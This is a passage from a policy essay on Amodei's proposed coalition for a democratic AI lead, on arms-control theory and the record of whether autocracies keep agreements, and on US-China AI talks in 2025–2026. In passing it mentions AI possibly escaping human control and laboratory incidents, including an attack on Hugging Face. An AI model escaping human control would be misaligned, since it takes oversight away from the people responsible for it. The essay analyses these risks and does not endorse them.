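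Progress in small steps is another difficulty. Rivals may not think any single new model is worth a confrontation between nuclear powers, so a state could keep advancing without crossing an obvious line. If AI then began to improve itself quickly, rivals might have little time to react.

The proposal is more convincing as a warning to the entente. The bigger the lead a coalition seeks, the more reason its rivals have to attack before it gets there. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it believed American companies were close to AGI. International relations scholars call this problem the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look to another like preparations for aggression. Amodei's coalition could reduce the danger by offering China a share of the benefits early, but only if China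 believed the offer.

### Whether democracies could keep a lead

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds Amodei's account of Chinese domination "more asserted than demonstrated". A lead in AI can mean several things. One country might have the best model while the other puts AI into more factories or builds more robots. A country whose model scores highly on a mathematics test still needs minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers to build drones. Bauschard would judge a lead by specific gaps in ability, such as cyberattacks that the other side cannot detect or recover from, and by whether those gaps last beyond the next release.

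The lead in models is also much smaller than the lead in chips. Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier. According to The Decoder, Anthropic attributes this partly to chip smuggling and the use of American computing power through data centres abroad. Distillation narrows the gap further.

The amount of time a lead can buy depends partly on how the follower keeps up. Suppose that a share c of its progress comes from copying the leader, and that this share slows down whenever the leader does. If the lead is measured in months of normal progress, then:

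Delay the leader can afford = lead / (1 − c)

If the follower copies nothing, a leader with a six-month lead can delay by six months before the follower catches up, which is Amodei's limit. If half of the follower's progress comes from copying, the leader can delay by twelve months. Measures against theft and distillation would probably lengthen the lead, but they would also reduce how much a slowdown in America slows China.

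Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Kapoor and Narayanan think open-weight models are only a few months behind. If China is that close too, democracies could not delay that long under Amodei's rule unless China also slowed down or depended heavily on copying. Global coordination therefore matters more to the plan than its place as the third step suggests.

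Supporters of a lead can answer that even a few months might be decisive once AI builds its own successors, and Amodei argues that an authoritarian country must not reach this stage first. This answer has some force, but it conflicts with the idea that a lead provides a buffer for caution. If whoever automates AI research first wins, the last months before that point are the worst time to use the lead for caution, even though caution matters most then.

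### Whether the leader would bargain

A country with a large lead has less need of an agreement. The economist Kaushik Basu, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, notes in Mint that the only time anyone used atomic bombs in war was when the United States had a monopoly on them. He argues that restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and other countries had acquired the bomb, and that the same logic may apply to AI. He wants the United States to seek a global agreement with China, and sees no reason for it to develop AI at full speed even if that fails.

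The argument rests on a single case. The United States dropped both bombs at the end of a world war, then did not use the weapon again in the four remaining years of its monopoly. Restraint during the Cold War was also partly luck, given the number of near misses. If more countries had advanced AI, an accident could begin in more places. Amodei could add that if a monopoly is dangerous when a democracy holds it, it would be worse if a dictator did. Basu's example does not refute that, but it is a reason not to assume that a democracy would use an overwhelming advantage gently.

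The same history gives reason to doubt that bargaining from a lead works. In 1946 the United States, still the only nuclear power, offered to give up its bombs once an international system of inspection was working. The Soviet Union, which wanted the bombs destroyed first, rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Falcucci notes in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that Amodei has mentioned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). But those talks began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. Two cases prove little about AI, but in both the weaker side had a reason to delay a deal until it was stronger.

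A bargain also requires the leading coalition to keep its promises. If China gave up competing in return for medicines, trade and access to AI, it would depend on the coalition to keep providing them. The stronger the coalition became, the less China could do if the coalition stopped.

Neither government seems eager to negotiate so far. According to Alberto's newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump turned down Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony and exclude China from AI governance. Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, thinks Amodei's language makes this worse because China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He also cites a study which found that negative portrayals of an adversary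 made the public more resistant to cooperating with it. He would begin with the vulnerabilities both sides share, but accepts that Amodei's case for export controls may still be sound.

According to Fortune (2026), some experts favour an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. People who want democracies to lead first reply that export controls give the United States something to trade in such talks. This is plausible only if the United States is willing to relax the controls, which Amodei opposes.

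### Whether the leading democracy would stay democratic

The strategy assumes that the leading country will still be a democracy when it has the strongest AI. The United States holds most of the coalition's computing capacity, and its score on V-Dem's liberal index fell further in 2025 than any other country's. Current Affairs accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping arm a president who, it says, has just invaded another country.

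Amodei warns that democracies armed with AI could turn on their own people, as an immune system can turn on the body, and he acknowledges that some of their safeguards are eroding. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would completely forbid domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. He also worries that autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button". In his June essay, he suggests that a court or legal review panel might be able to switch such weapons off, and he proposes banning their domestic use and giving anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's.

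These are sensible rules, but a government would have to impose them on itself. Amodei would make similar safeguards a condition of joining the coalition, but it is hard to see who would enforce that condition against the United States. The European Union has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. Allies have some leverage, since Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce them, but a country that used it against Washington might lose American protection.

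Competition with China can also become a reason to give the executive more control over AI at home. Fortune reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting some frontier models and releasing others, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control of frontier AI because the security risks are real. He fears this could lead to "self-entrenching power concentration", with intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees in charge. He wants security measures that also distribute some power.

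Proponents' best reply is that an American president still faces courts, elections and a press that can criticise him, while China's leader faces much weaker checks. This supports preferring an American lead to a Chinese one, if those are the only choices. It is a weaker argument for making the American lead as large as possible, because nonplus ranks a democratic leader allying with an AI company alongside an autocracy overtaking democracies in AI as a way a tiny group could come to rule.

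### Whether racing weakens safety

Amodei concedes that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further, arguing that the entente is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of its ethics, because a country gains nothing by building AGI first if nobody knows how to control it. Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's essays because Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but treats it as an obedient tool of governments when he discusses China.

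The contradiction is only partial, because AI might prove controllable with enough care, and it would then matter who controlled it. A lead over China would give American companies time to take that care, but only if they did not use the time to race one another. OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete even if China had no AI industry. This is why the second step of Amodei's plan is for companies in democracies to agree on standards and limits. He acknowledges that some forms of this coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support.

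How much risk a democracy should accept depends on how bad an autocratic lead would be. Suppose that racing raises the chance of an AI disaster from 5% to 15% but lowers the chance that an autocracy takes the lead from 40% to 10%. Racing then makes a disaster 10 percentage points more likely and an autocratic lead 30 points less likely, so it is the better choice only if an autocratic lead would be more than a third as bad as the disaster. Someone who expects the disaster to mean extinction, and the dictatorship to end one day, might well think it would be less than a third as bad, but someone who expects a permanent, worldwide dictatorship could reasonably disagree.

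The numbers are invented, and the two dangers overlap. Amodei warns that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, so an autocratic lead could end in an AI disaster. This strengthens the case for staying ahead if the American companies are more careful. But the attack on Hugging Face came from an American laboratory, and Amodei acknowledges similar, though less severe, incidents at his own. An agreement that slowed both countries could reduce the risk of accidents without giving either one the lead, if each could check that the other was complying.

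## Whether autocracies make and keep agreements

States have long tried to limit one another's weapons but have seldom succeeded. In the 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year. Both democracies and autocracies have signed such agreements, and both have refused or abandoned them. If the Bulletin is right that autocracy impedes cooperation, autocracies should make fewer agreements than democracies that face similar rivals, or break more of the ones they make.

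### Why rivals seldom agree to limit arms

Two states that expect to end up with equally strong armies would both save money by agreeing to keep smaller ones of equal strength. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state can prove it is keeping such an agreement by letting inspectors in. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch cheating immediately, so neither side would have to trust the other. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why states don't make these agreements, therefore doesn't explain why states that would gain from one still keep inspectors out.

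In their model, state B may build new weapons and state A may try to stop it. In each round, A either takes costly action against B, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a share of what they are disputing. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still invest secretly in arms. The attempt costs B money and may fail, but success would force A to offer better terms from then on. Without a deal, B will invest whenever it can, and A may answer with war or an arms race.

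In a deal, B promises not to arm and A rewards it with better terms. Suppose B keeps inspectors out, so that A has to rely on spies and satellites. B can then be expected to keep its promise only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is B's incentive to cheat. The secret effort succeeds with probability λ, in which case B gains W − V, the difference between its position once armed and its position if A punishes it. The effort costs k, and δ discounts gains that arrive in the next round. The left side is what B risks losing by cheating. The deal creates a surplus S, so S is the most A can offer as a reward. A withdraws the reward if it finds out about the effort, which happens if the effort succeeds (probability λ) or if it fails and A detects it anyway (probability τ(1 − λ)).

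Better spying raises τ and makes a deal easier, while a more decisive weapon raises W and makes it harder. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspectors than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and easy to tell apart from civilian ships.

Admitting inspectors raises τ further. If inspectors learned only whether B was complying, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In practice they also learn about B's weaknesses, which improves A's prospects in a war. A might then do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, and B, foreseeing this, refuses to let the inspectors in. A workable deal needs enough inspection to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A would rather attack.

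### A numerical example

A simpler, invented case shows how both conditions can fail at once. A deal would save each of two rivals $10 billion. A state that cheats without being caught gets $40 billion, and one that is caught gets nothing because the deal collapses. If inspectors detect cheating with probability p, a state does at least as well by complying when

10 ≥ 40 × (1 − p)

so p has to be at least 75%.

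Inspections also reveal secrets. Suppose the deal saves the inspected state $10 billion, but each percentage point of detection costs it $0.1 billion in lost military advantage, whether or not it cheats. The 75 points its rival needs then cost $7.5 billion, and the state still comes out $2.5 billion ahead. If each point costs $0.2 billion, the same inspections cost $15 billion. The state would then accept at most 50 points of detection, which is too few for its rival to agree to a deal.

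A closed society could make this worse in two ways. First, it would need more inspection, because outsiders learn less from what its journalists, companies and legislators publish than they would in an open society. Suppose that, without inspections, a rival would detect cheating 45% of the time in an open society and 15% of the time in a closed one. To reach 75%, inspectors would have to add 30 points in the open society and 60 in the closed one. Second, a closed government has more to hide, so it may lose more from each point that inspectors add.

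| | Inspection needed | Cost at $0.1 billion a point | Cost at $0.2 billion a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open society | 30 points | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Closed society | 60 points | $6 billion | $12 billion |

In this example, only the closed society with expensive leaks would lose more than the $10 billion that the deal saves. Being closed or having expensive leaks would alone reduce the gains from a deal, but not enough to rule it out.

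Coe and Vaynman make both halves of this argument. They imagine two states, one with a free press and civilian-owned factories, and one where the government controls the press and the army runs the factories. They conclude that inspections would be riskier for the second. They also expect two open rivals to reach agreements more often. But they leave that prediction for others to test, and it concerns closed states, which are not quite the same as autocracies, since a democracy can guard its weapons laboratories as closely as any other state.

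### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman compare their theory with three sets of negotiations. The arms races involved account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Spying could not confirm the suspension. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before the war, and it concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

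Thorough inspections could have settled the matter, but they would have endangered Saddam's life. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to see his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits that Saddam and his officials obstructed were to sites of this kind, and in captured recordings they discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

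Coe and Vaynman think the war would not have happened without this trade-off. That seems too confident, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might have found other reasons to continue. The case does support a link between personal rule and resistance to inspection, since the secret most worth protecting was how to reach Saddam himself. A regime that could survive its leader's death would have less to fear from inspectors seeing his home.

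Between the world wars, however, democracies refused inspection too. The naval treaties signed at Washington and London limited large warships and held back competition in building them until the mid-1930s. The treaties included no inspections, which were unnecessary because spies and newspapers would notice a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and air forces were harder to check, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly.

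France insisted on inspections for any agreement on land and air forces. Allied supervision of defeated Germany had already shown that inspections could work, at least when the inspected state had no choice. But Britain was very short of war material, and the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The British feared that if France saw the shortage, it would stop believing their promise to defend it. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much from inspections about the defences of the Philippines. The proposed limits came to nothing. Domestic politics mattered more at the end of the naval treaties, which Germany and Japan abandoned after political changes at home.

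The Soviet Union was a one-party state both when its Cold War negotiations with the United States succeeded and when they failed. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreements in 1972, because by then satellites could count missiles in their silos. Satellites could not reliably track the smaller missiles on mobile launchers that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty later banned, so the United States at first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", until its officials realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in American weapons factories on those terms.

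The two sides solved the problem by inspecting less. Each would open one missile factory to inspectors, and the United States devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the treaty in December 1987. Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to open up the Soviet Union by then, which probably helped, and which someone could cite as evidence that regime type is decisive. But it does not explain why the Americans had to retreat from their own proposal.

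These cases are not a random sample, and officials who said they feared leaks may sometimes have simply wanted to keep arming. The cases still refute the idea that only autocracies keep inspectors out. They also suggest some remedies, since better satellites can replace inspectors and a narrow sensor can limit what inspectors learn. A neutral inspectorate could in theory report only whether a state was complying, but Iraq had good reason to doubt that its inspectors were neutral.

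### Whether autocracies cooperate less in general

On simple averages, autocracies look like less reliable partners than democracies. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Autocratization and the Decline of International Cooperation* (2022) compares index ratings of 137 developing and emerging countries on a ten-point scale. Autocracies score 2.45 points lower than democracies for credibility in keeping agreements, and 2.08 points lower for reliable and peaceful regional cooperation. The credibility gap is wider than the gap in fighting corruption (2.14 points). In a more recent edition of the index, described in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *More autocracies worldwide but democratic resistance is growing*, autocracies again trail democracies in international cooperation.

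These gaps are large, but their cause is unclear. The two groups differ in wealth, political stability and the number of hostile neighbours, and the 2022 analysis does not adjust for any of these differences. The analysts who write the ratings know which governments are autocratic and may mark them down for it. The sample also leaves out the rich democracies, including the United States, whose reliability matters a great deal for any agreement on AI.

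Tarlea and Weiler (2025) found a more complicated pattern in *What Drives International Cooperation?*, which does adjust for other differences. They examined 1,567 documents that World Trade Organization members submitted during the Doha Round, a long and ultimately unsuccessful set of trade talks. They counted a joint submission by two members as cooperation and compared pairs of countries from 2000 to 2011, adjusting for distance, language, the size of the two economies and colonial ties.

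| Pair of countries | Chance of cooperating in a year, almost no trade | Chance of cooperating in a year, highest trade |
|---|---|---|
| Two democracies | about 15% | almost 80% |
| A democracy and an autocracy | about 15% | almost 50% |
| Two autocracies | about 20% | about the same or slightly lower |

Among countries that hardly traded, cooperation was about equally common whatever their regimes. Autocratic pairs cooperated slightly more often, but the difference could be due to chance. Democracies became more cooperative only where trade gave them a reason to. A democracy and an autocracy that traded heavily were much more likely to cooperate than two democracies that did not. Tarlea and Weiler suggest that exporters lobby for cooperation and that democratic governments are easier to lobby. Their results concern willingness to take a common position, which is very different from keeping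 a promise that requires sacrifice.

Autocrats make some kinds of international commitment more readily than elected leaders do. They sign more investment treaties, which let foreign companies take a government to arbitration, and they appear to comply more often. By 2013, investors had brought 19 cases against Mexico and 15 against Canada but none against Belarus or Qatar. The lack of cases is limited evidence of good faith, because a company that depends on a dictator's goodwill may prefer not to sue him.

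Trade agreements may also make autocracies less aggressive. *Autocracies and the international sources of cooperation* (Mazumder 2017) found that between 1965 and 1999, autocracies more central to the network of trade agreements started fewer military disputes. The effect faded as countries became more democratic. Mazumder's explanation is that these autocracies published more about their economies, so other states had less to guess about. If that is right, closed governments benefit most from agreements that make them more transparent. But autocracies that were already peaceful may have found it easier to join such agreements, which would explain part of the pattern.

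Autocracies cooperate most willingly when it helps them survive. Cottiero and Schneider (2025), in *International Financial Institutions and the Promotion of Autocratic Resilience*, collected data on the loans that 20 development lenders with mostly autocratic members made to 143 countries between 1967 and 2021. These lenders gave more to authoritarian governments that faced coups, conflict or pressure for democracy. They did not lend more to democracies in trouble, and lenders run by democracies showed no consistent pattern. Autocrats can evidently sustain institutions for decades, but their success with lending is a poor guide to their success with arms inspections, because a loan strengthens the ruler who receives it and an inspection may expose him.

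### Personalist regimes and other autocracies

Averages for all autocracies may hide differences between a dictator who answers to nobody and one whose colleagues can remove him. Political scientists have looked for such differences in military threats. A leader who threatens another country and then backs down may lose office, and this risk makes the threat more believable. Political scientists call the domestic penalty for backing down an audience cost. They long assumed that democratic leaders' threats were more believable because voters could punish them for backing down.

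Estimates for disputes between 1946 and 1999 suggest that the advantage disappears once autocracies are divided into types. The estimates account for relative power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute. A lower figure means countries more often took the threat seriously enough not to fight back.

| Government making the threat | Estimated chance that the target responds with military action |
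|---|---|
| Established democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Monarchy in which the royal family rules together | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| Democracy less than three years old | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

This is probably because a party or junta can punish its leader. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and Argentina's junta replaced three presidents between 1976 and 1983. A personalist ruler controls the secret police and senior appointments, so he can dismiss or arrest his critics before they organise. Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of North Korea's Politburo.

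If the same logic applied to promises, a state could reasonably sign an agreement with a party regime that it would not sign with a personalist one. But colleagues who would punish a leader for a failed bluff might approve if he cheated on an agreement and got away with it. Trade data also give this theory less support. Tarlea and Weiler expected party regimes to be the most cooperative autocracies, and pairs of party regimes did cooperate in about 40% of cases, compared with under 10% for pairs of military regimes. In dealings with democracies, however, they found no clear difference between party regimes and a group that combined personalist regimes with monarchies.

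Regime type still matters because the limits on an autocrat can disappear faster than those on a democratic leader. China's legislature removed the presidency's two-term limit in 2018 with almost no opposition. A foreign government that had relied on collective leadership in Beijing would have had to reconsider how reliable China's promises were. Elected leaders can also weaken the courts and legislatures that restrain them, but it usually takes them longer and they meet more resistance.

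### What autocratization has done to international bodies

Even if established autocracies can cooperate, countries might become less cooperative as they turn autocratic. Debre and Sommerer (2023), in *Weathering the Storm?*, studied a related question, whether the members of 73 prominent international organisations had become less democratic. Between 2011 and 2020, members' average democracy score fell in 62 of the organisations, compared with 16 in the decade before, but the average fall was only about three percentage points. Few organisations came close to having an autocratic majority, and none of those had previously had a stable democratic one.

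The change was greater in organisations whose members used to resemble one another. The European Union and NATO no longer consist only of democracies, and nearly all the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations are autocracies again. This can matter where decisions need everyone's consent, because one government can block them. However, Debre and Sommerer measured who belongs to these organisations, and an organisation can achieve less without losing any members.

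The effect of members' regimes on how an international organisation works seems to depend on the organisation's purpose. *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations* examines 40 bodies between 1950 and 2019 and finds a link between members' regimes and institutional design only among those with a general mandate. In bodies with a specific task, democracies and autocracies had less reason to want different rules. An agency set up only to check limits on AI would have a specific task, although an unusually intrusive one.

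Autocracies have not led the withdrawals from international agreements either. Britain left the European Union after a referendum, and the United States has withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice. Over the same period, China launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Autocratization may still be partly to blame for withdrawals, because a leader who resents limits on his power at home may resent international ones as well. President Trump took the United States out of the Paris agreement in his first term, when V-Dem still classed the country as a liberal democracy, and again in his second, as its democracy score was falling sharply. His nationalism explains both withdrawals better than the country's regime type does.

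Governments that are becoming more autocratic are more likely than stable regimes to accept recommendations in the Universal Periodic Review, in which United Nations members comment on one another's human rights records. One explanation is that leaders in an uncertain position want to reassure foreigners. But accepting a recommendation is easy, and a government can do so without carrying it out.

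### Political upheaval as an opening for arms control

Vaynman argues that instability in a rival country can help states reach formal agreements. A state has no reason to negotiate if it is sure that its rival will cheat, and an informal understanding may be enough if it is sure that the rival will show restraint. Upheaval in the rival country, such as a change of leader or widespread unrest, makes it harder to be sure of either.

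States that used to trust each other may then "hedge" by writing down their understanding and exchanging some information. States that used to expect cheating may risk an agreement, but only with intensive inspection. In Vaynman's account, a state is most uncertain when it thinks its rival is equally likely to have strong or weak reasons to cheat. A risky agreement becomes worth trying when a state moves from confident distrust towards that point.

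An invented example shows why. A state gains $10 billion from a deal if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses $5 billion with strict inspection, which catches the cheating early, and $20 billion without it. A state that puts the chance of cheating at 90% would expect to lose $3.5 billion even with strict inspection (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5). If upheaval lowers its estimate to 60%, it would expect to gain $1 billion with strict inspection (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5) but still lose $8 billion without it. The state still thinks its rival will probably cheat, but it now has a reason to negotiate.

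Vaynman thinks that American and Soviet doubts about what the other side would do probably made the INF Treaty possible. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met with him and argued about whether the Soviet Union's new leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had already been studying Reagan's troubles, including the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 midterm elections. Vaynman's book also covers India and Pakistan, and Israel and Egypt.

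Autocratization is a form of upheaval, so by Vaynman's argument it might create opportunities for agreement while it is under way. Those opportunities would end if the new ruler consolidated power and his rivals became confident that he would cheat. Upheaval can also ruin an existing agreement, because the people who negotiated it may lose their jobs. The argument explains when rivals might sign an agreement, but is less useful for predicting whether they will comply ten years later.

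### A treaty broken in secret and treaties left in the open

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest counterexample to the claim that autocracies keep their agreements. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

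Soviet leaders then expanded the programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on it, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force.

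Restraints on a leader protect an agreement only if the people who can enforce them want the agreement kept. The Soviet Union of the 1970s was a party regime with a collective leadership, so its programme was not the whim of an unchecked dictator. Other countries found threats from this type of regime as credible as threats from democracies. Leonid Brezhnev's colleagues could have removed him, as they had helped to remove Khrushchev, but they did not want to punish him for a programme that the state supported.

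The convention also does not fit Coe and Vaynman's theory well. Biological weapons work is small in scale and looks like ordinary medical research, so spies were unlikely to detect cheating, and a treaty without inspectors should have seemed worthless. A plausible explanation is that the United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and believed that a rival would gain little from keeping them. In the numerical example, American officials would have put the value of undetected cheating well below $40 billion.

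A democracy would probably have found it harder to hide as much for as long. In the United States, a programme with tens of thousands of staff would have needed money from Congress every year, and any of them could have gone to a newspaper. American officials did break the rules on a small scale. After President Nixon ordered the destruction of the country's toxin weapons, some CIA officers kept a store of shellfish toxin. A Senate committee exposed them in public hearings in 1975, about five years after the order. One comparison proves little, though, and it leaves out any secrets that were never found.

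When democracies abandon agreements, they more often do so openly. In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against nuclear missiles since 1972. It left six months later, as the treaty allowed. Russia objected but had time to adjust, and it responded by renouncing START II, another arms treaty, which had never taken effect.

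President Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 is harder to excuse. Iran, an autocracy, had accepted extensive inspections of its reactors and enrichment plants, and international inspectors had repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. After the withdrawal, Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year before it began to exceed them. The inspectors had little access to military bases, where Iran had reportedly tested explosives of the kind used in nuclear weapons, so they could not rule out violations there. As Coe and Vaynman observe, fuller access might have made the deal too dangerous for Iran to accept, because it would also have helped the United States identify targets to bomb.

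### Autocracy, personal rule or rivalry

Rivalry explains more of this record than regime type does. Leaked secrets are dangerous only if someone may use them, so the central trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's theory would hardly matter between friendly states. Britain and the United States resisted inspection when they had weaknesses to hide, and the Soviet Union accepted it when both sides found a method that revealed less.

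Autocracy still makes some agreements harder, mainly through secrecy. Trade concessions and loans are fairly easy to observe, so a partner can respond if the other side fails to deliver, and autocracies cooperate on such matters when it suits them. Autocracies are riskier partners when outsiders cannot easily see whether they are complying. A government that jails journalists and silences its legislature makes its compliance harder to verify, even if it intends to keep every promise, and so moves its country from the top row of the inspection table to the bottom.

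The evidence on personal rule is suggestive but thinner. Iraq shows how a ruler's fear for his safety can wreck inspections, and the figures on threats suggest that other governments find personalist leaders less believable. But those figures do not measure whether leaders keep agreements, and the worst known breach of the biological weapons ban took place under a government run by committee. Personal rule probably adds the most danger when inspectors would have to enter places on which the ruler's own security depends. States have made only about 225 arms control agreements in three centuries, some imposed on defeated states, and that may be too few to separate the effects of regime type from those of rivalry.

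## What talks on AI between the United States and China show

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. These talks seem to count against the view that nationalist or autocratic leaders cannot cooperate on AI, but how much depends on what the two agreed to. An agreement restrains a government only if it sets a duty specific enough to break, gives others a way to detect violations, and sets a penalty for them. Any broken promise can embarrass a government, so the last column of this table counts only penalties written into the agreement.

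| Step | Duty | Check | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | None, only a promise to cooperate on research and policy | None | None |
| US–China talks in Geneva, May 2024 | None | None | None |
| Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Keep the decision to use them in human hands | None | None |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 (not signed by the US) | None, only shared aims | None | None |
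| China's governance proposals, July 2025 | None, because they were proposals | None | None |
| AI incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | Perhaps to report serious incidents, but with no public definition | None announced | None announced |
| Trump and Xi on military AI, November 2026 | Keep humans involved in major military action, by the American account | None announced | None announced |

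### Declarations and talks from 2023 to 2025

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to study the risks together. The declaration left each country free to choose its own policies and did not require any of them to open laboratories to outsiders. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models. China also attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement.

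A week before the Seoul summit, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on it. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no second round before President Biden left office.

Biden and Xi went further in Lima that November, when both affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first statement of its kind between the two countries, although the United States had already adopted the policy in 2022, together with Britain and France. Of all the steps before 2026, it comes closest to an obligation. But outsiders cannot check whether either country complies, because nuclear command systems are among the secrets governments guard most closely. A president with five minutes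 to respond to an AI-generated warning would still formally make the decision, but would have little control over it.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Its aims included widening access to the technology and avoiding market concentration. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government thought the text lacked practical detail and neglected national security. An autocracy therefore accepted a text that two democracies rejected, but this is weak evidence of China's willingness to cooperate, since signing required almost nothing of it.

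In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in that city, and his government published a 13-point action plan. The plan included risk testing, shared information about threats and a larger role for the United Nations, but it gave no one the right to inspect Chinese laboratories. Days earlier, the Trump administration had published its own plan, which aimed to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. That September, a White House adviser told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

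Asia Times (2026) reports that China later formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. These partnerships show that China wants to lead international institutions on AI, but not whether it would let such an institution check its own work.

### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese account of the summit explicitly mentioned the two countries' competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. But within days, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. Both governments feared that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance,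 Beijing confirms* (2026).

The dialogue began in September as part of trade negotiations, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's Commerce Ministry described it as the first conversation on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Including AI in the trade negotiations gave it a place in regular meetings between senior officials, but also tied it to tariffs and made it easier for a trade dispute to interrupt the talks.

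After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced the incident channel and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

On 10 November Bessent said that the next round would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This suggests that the channel announced in September was not yet working. A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,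 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the rules do not define a serious incident, an official who does not report one has not clearly broken them.

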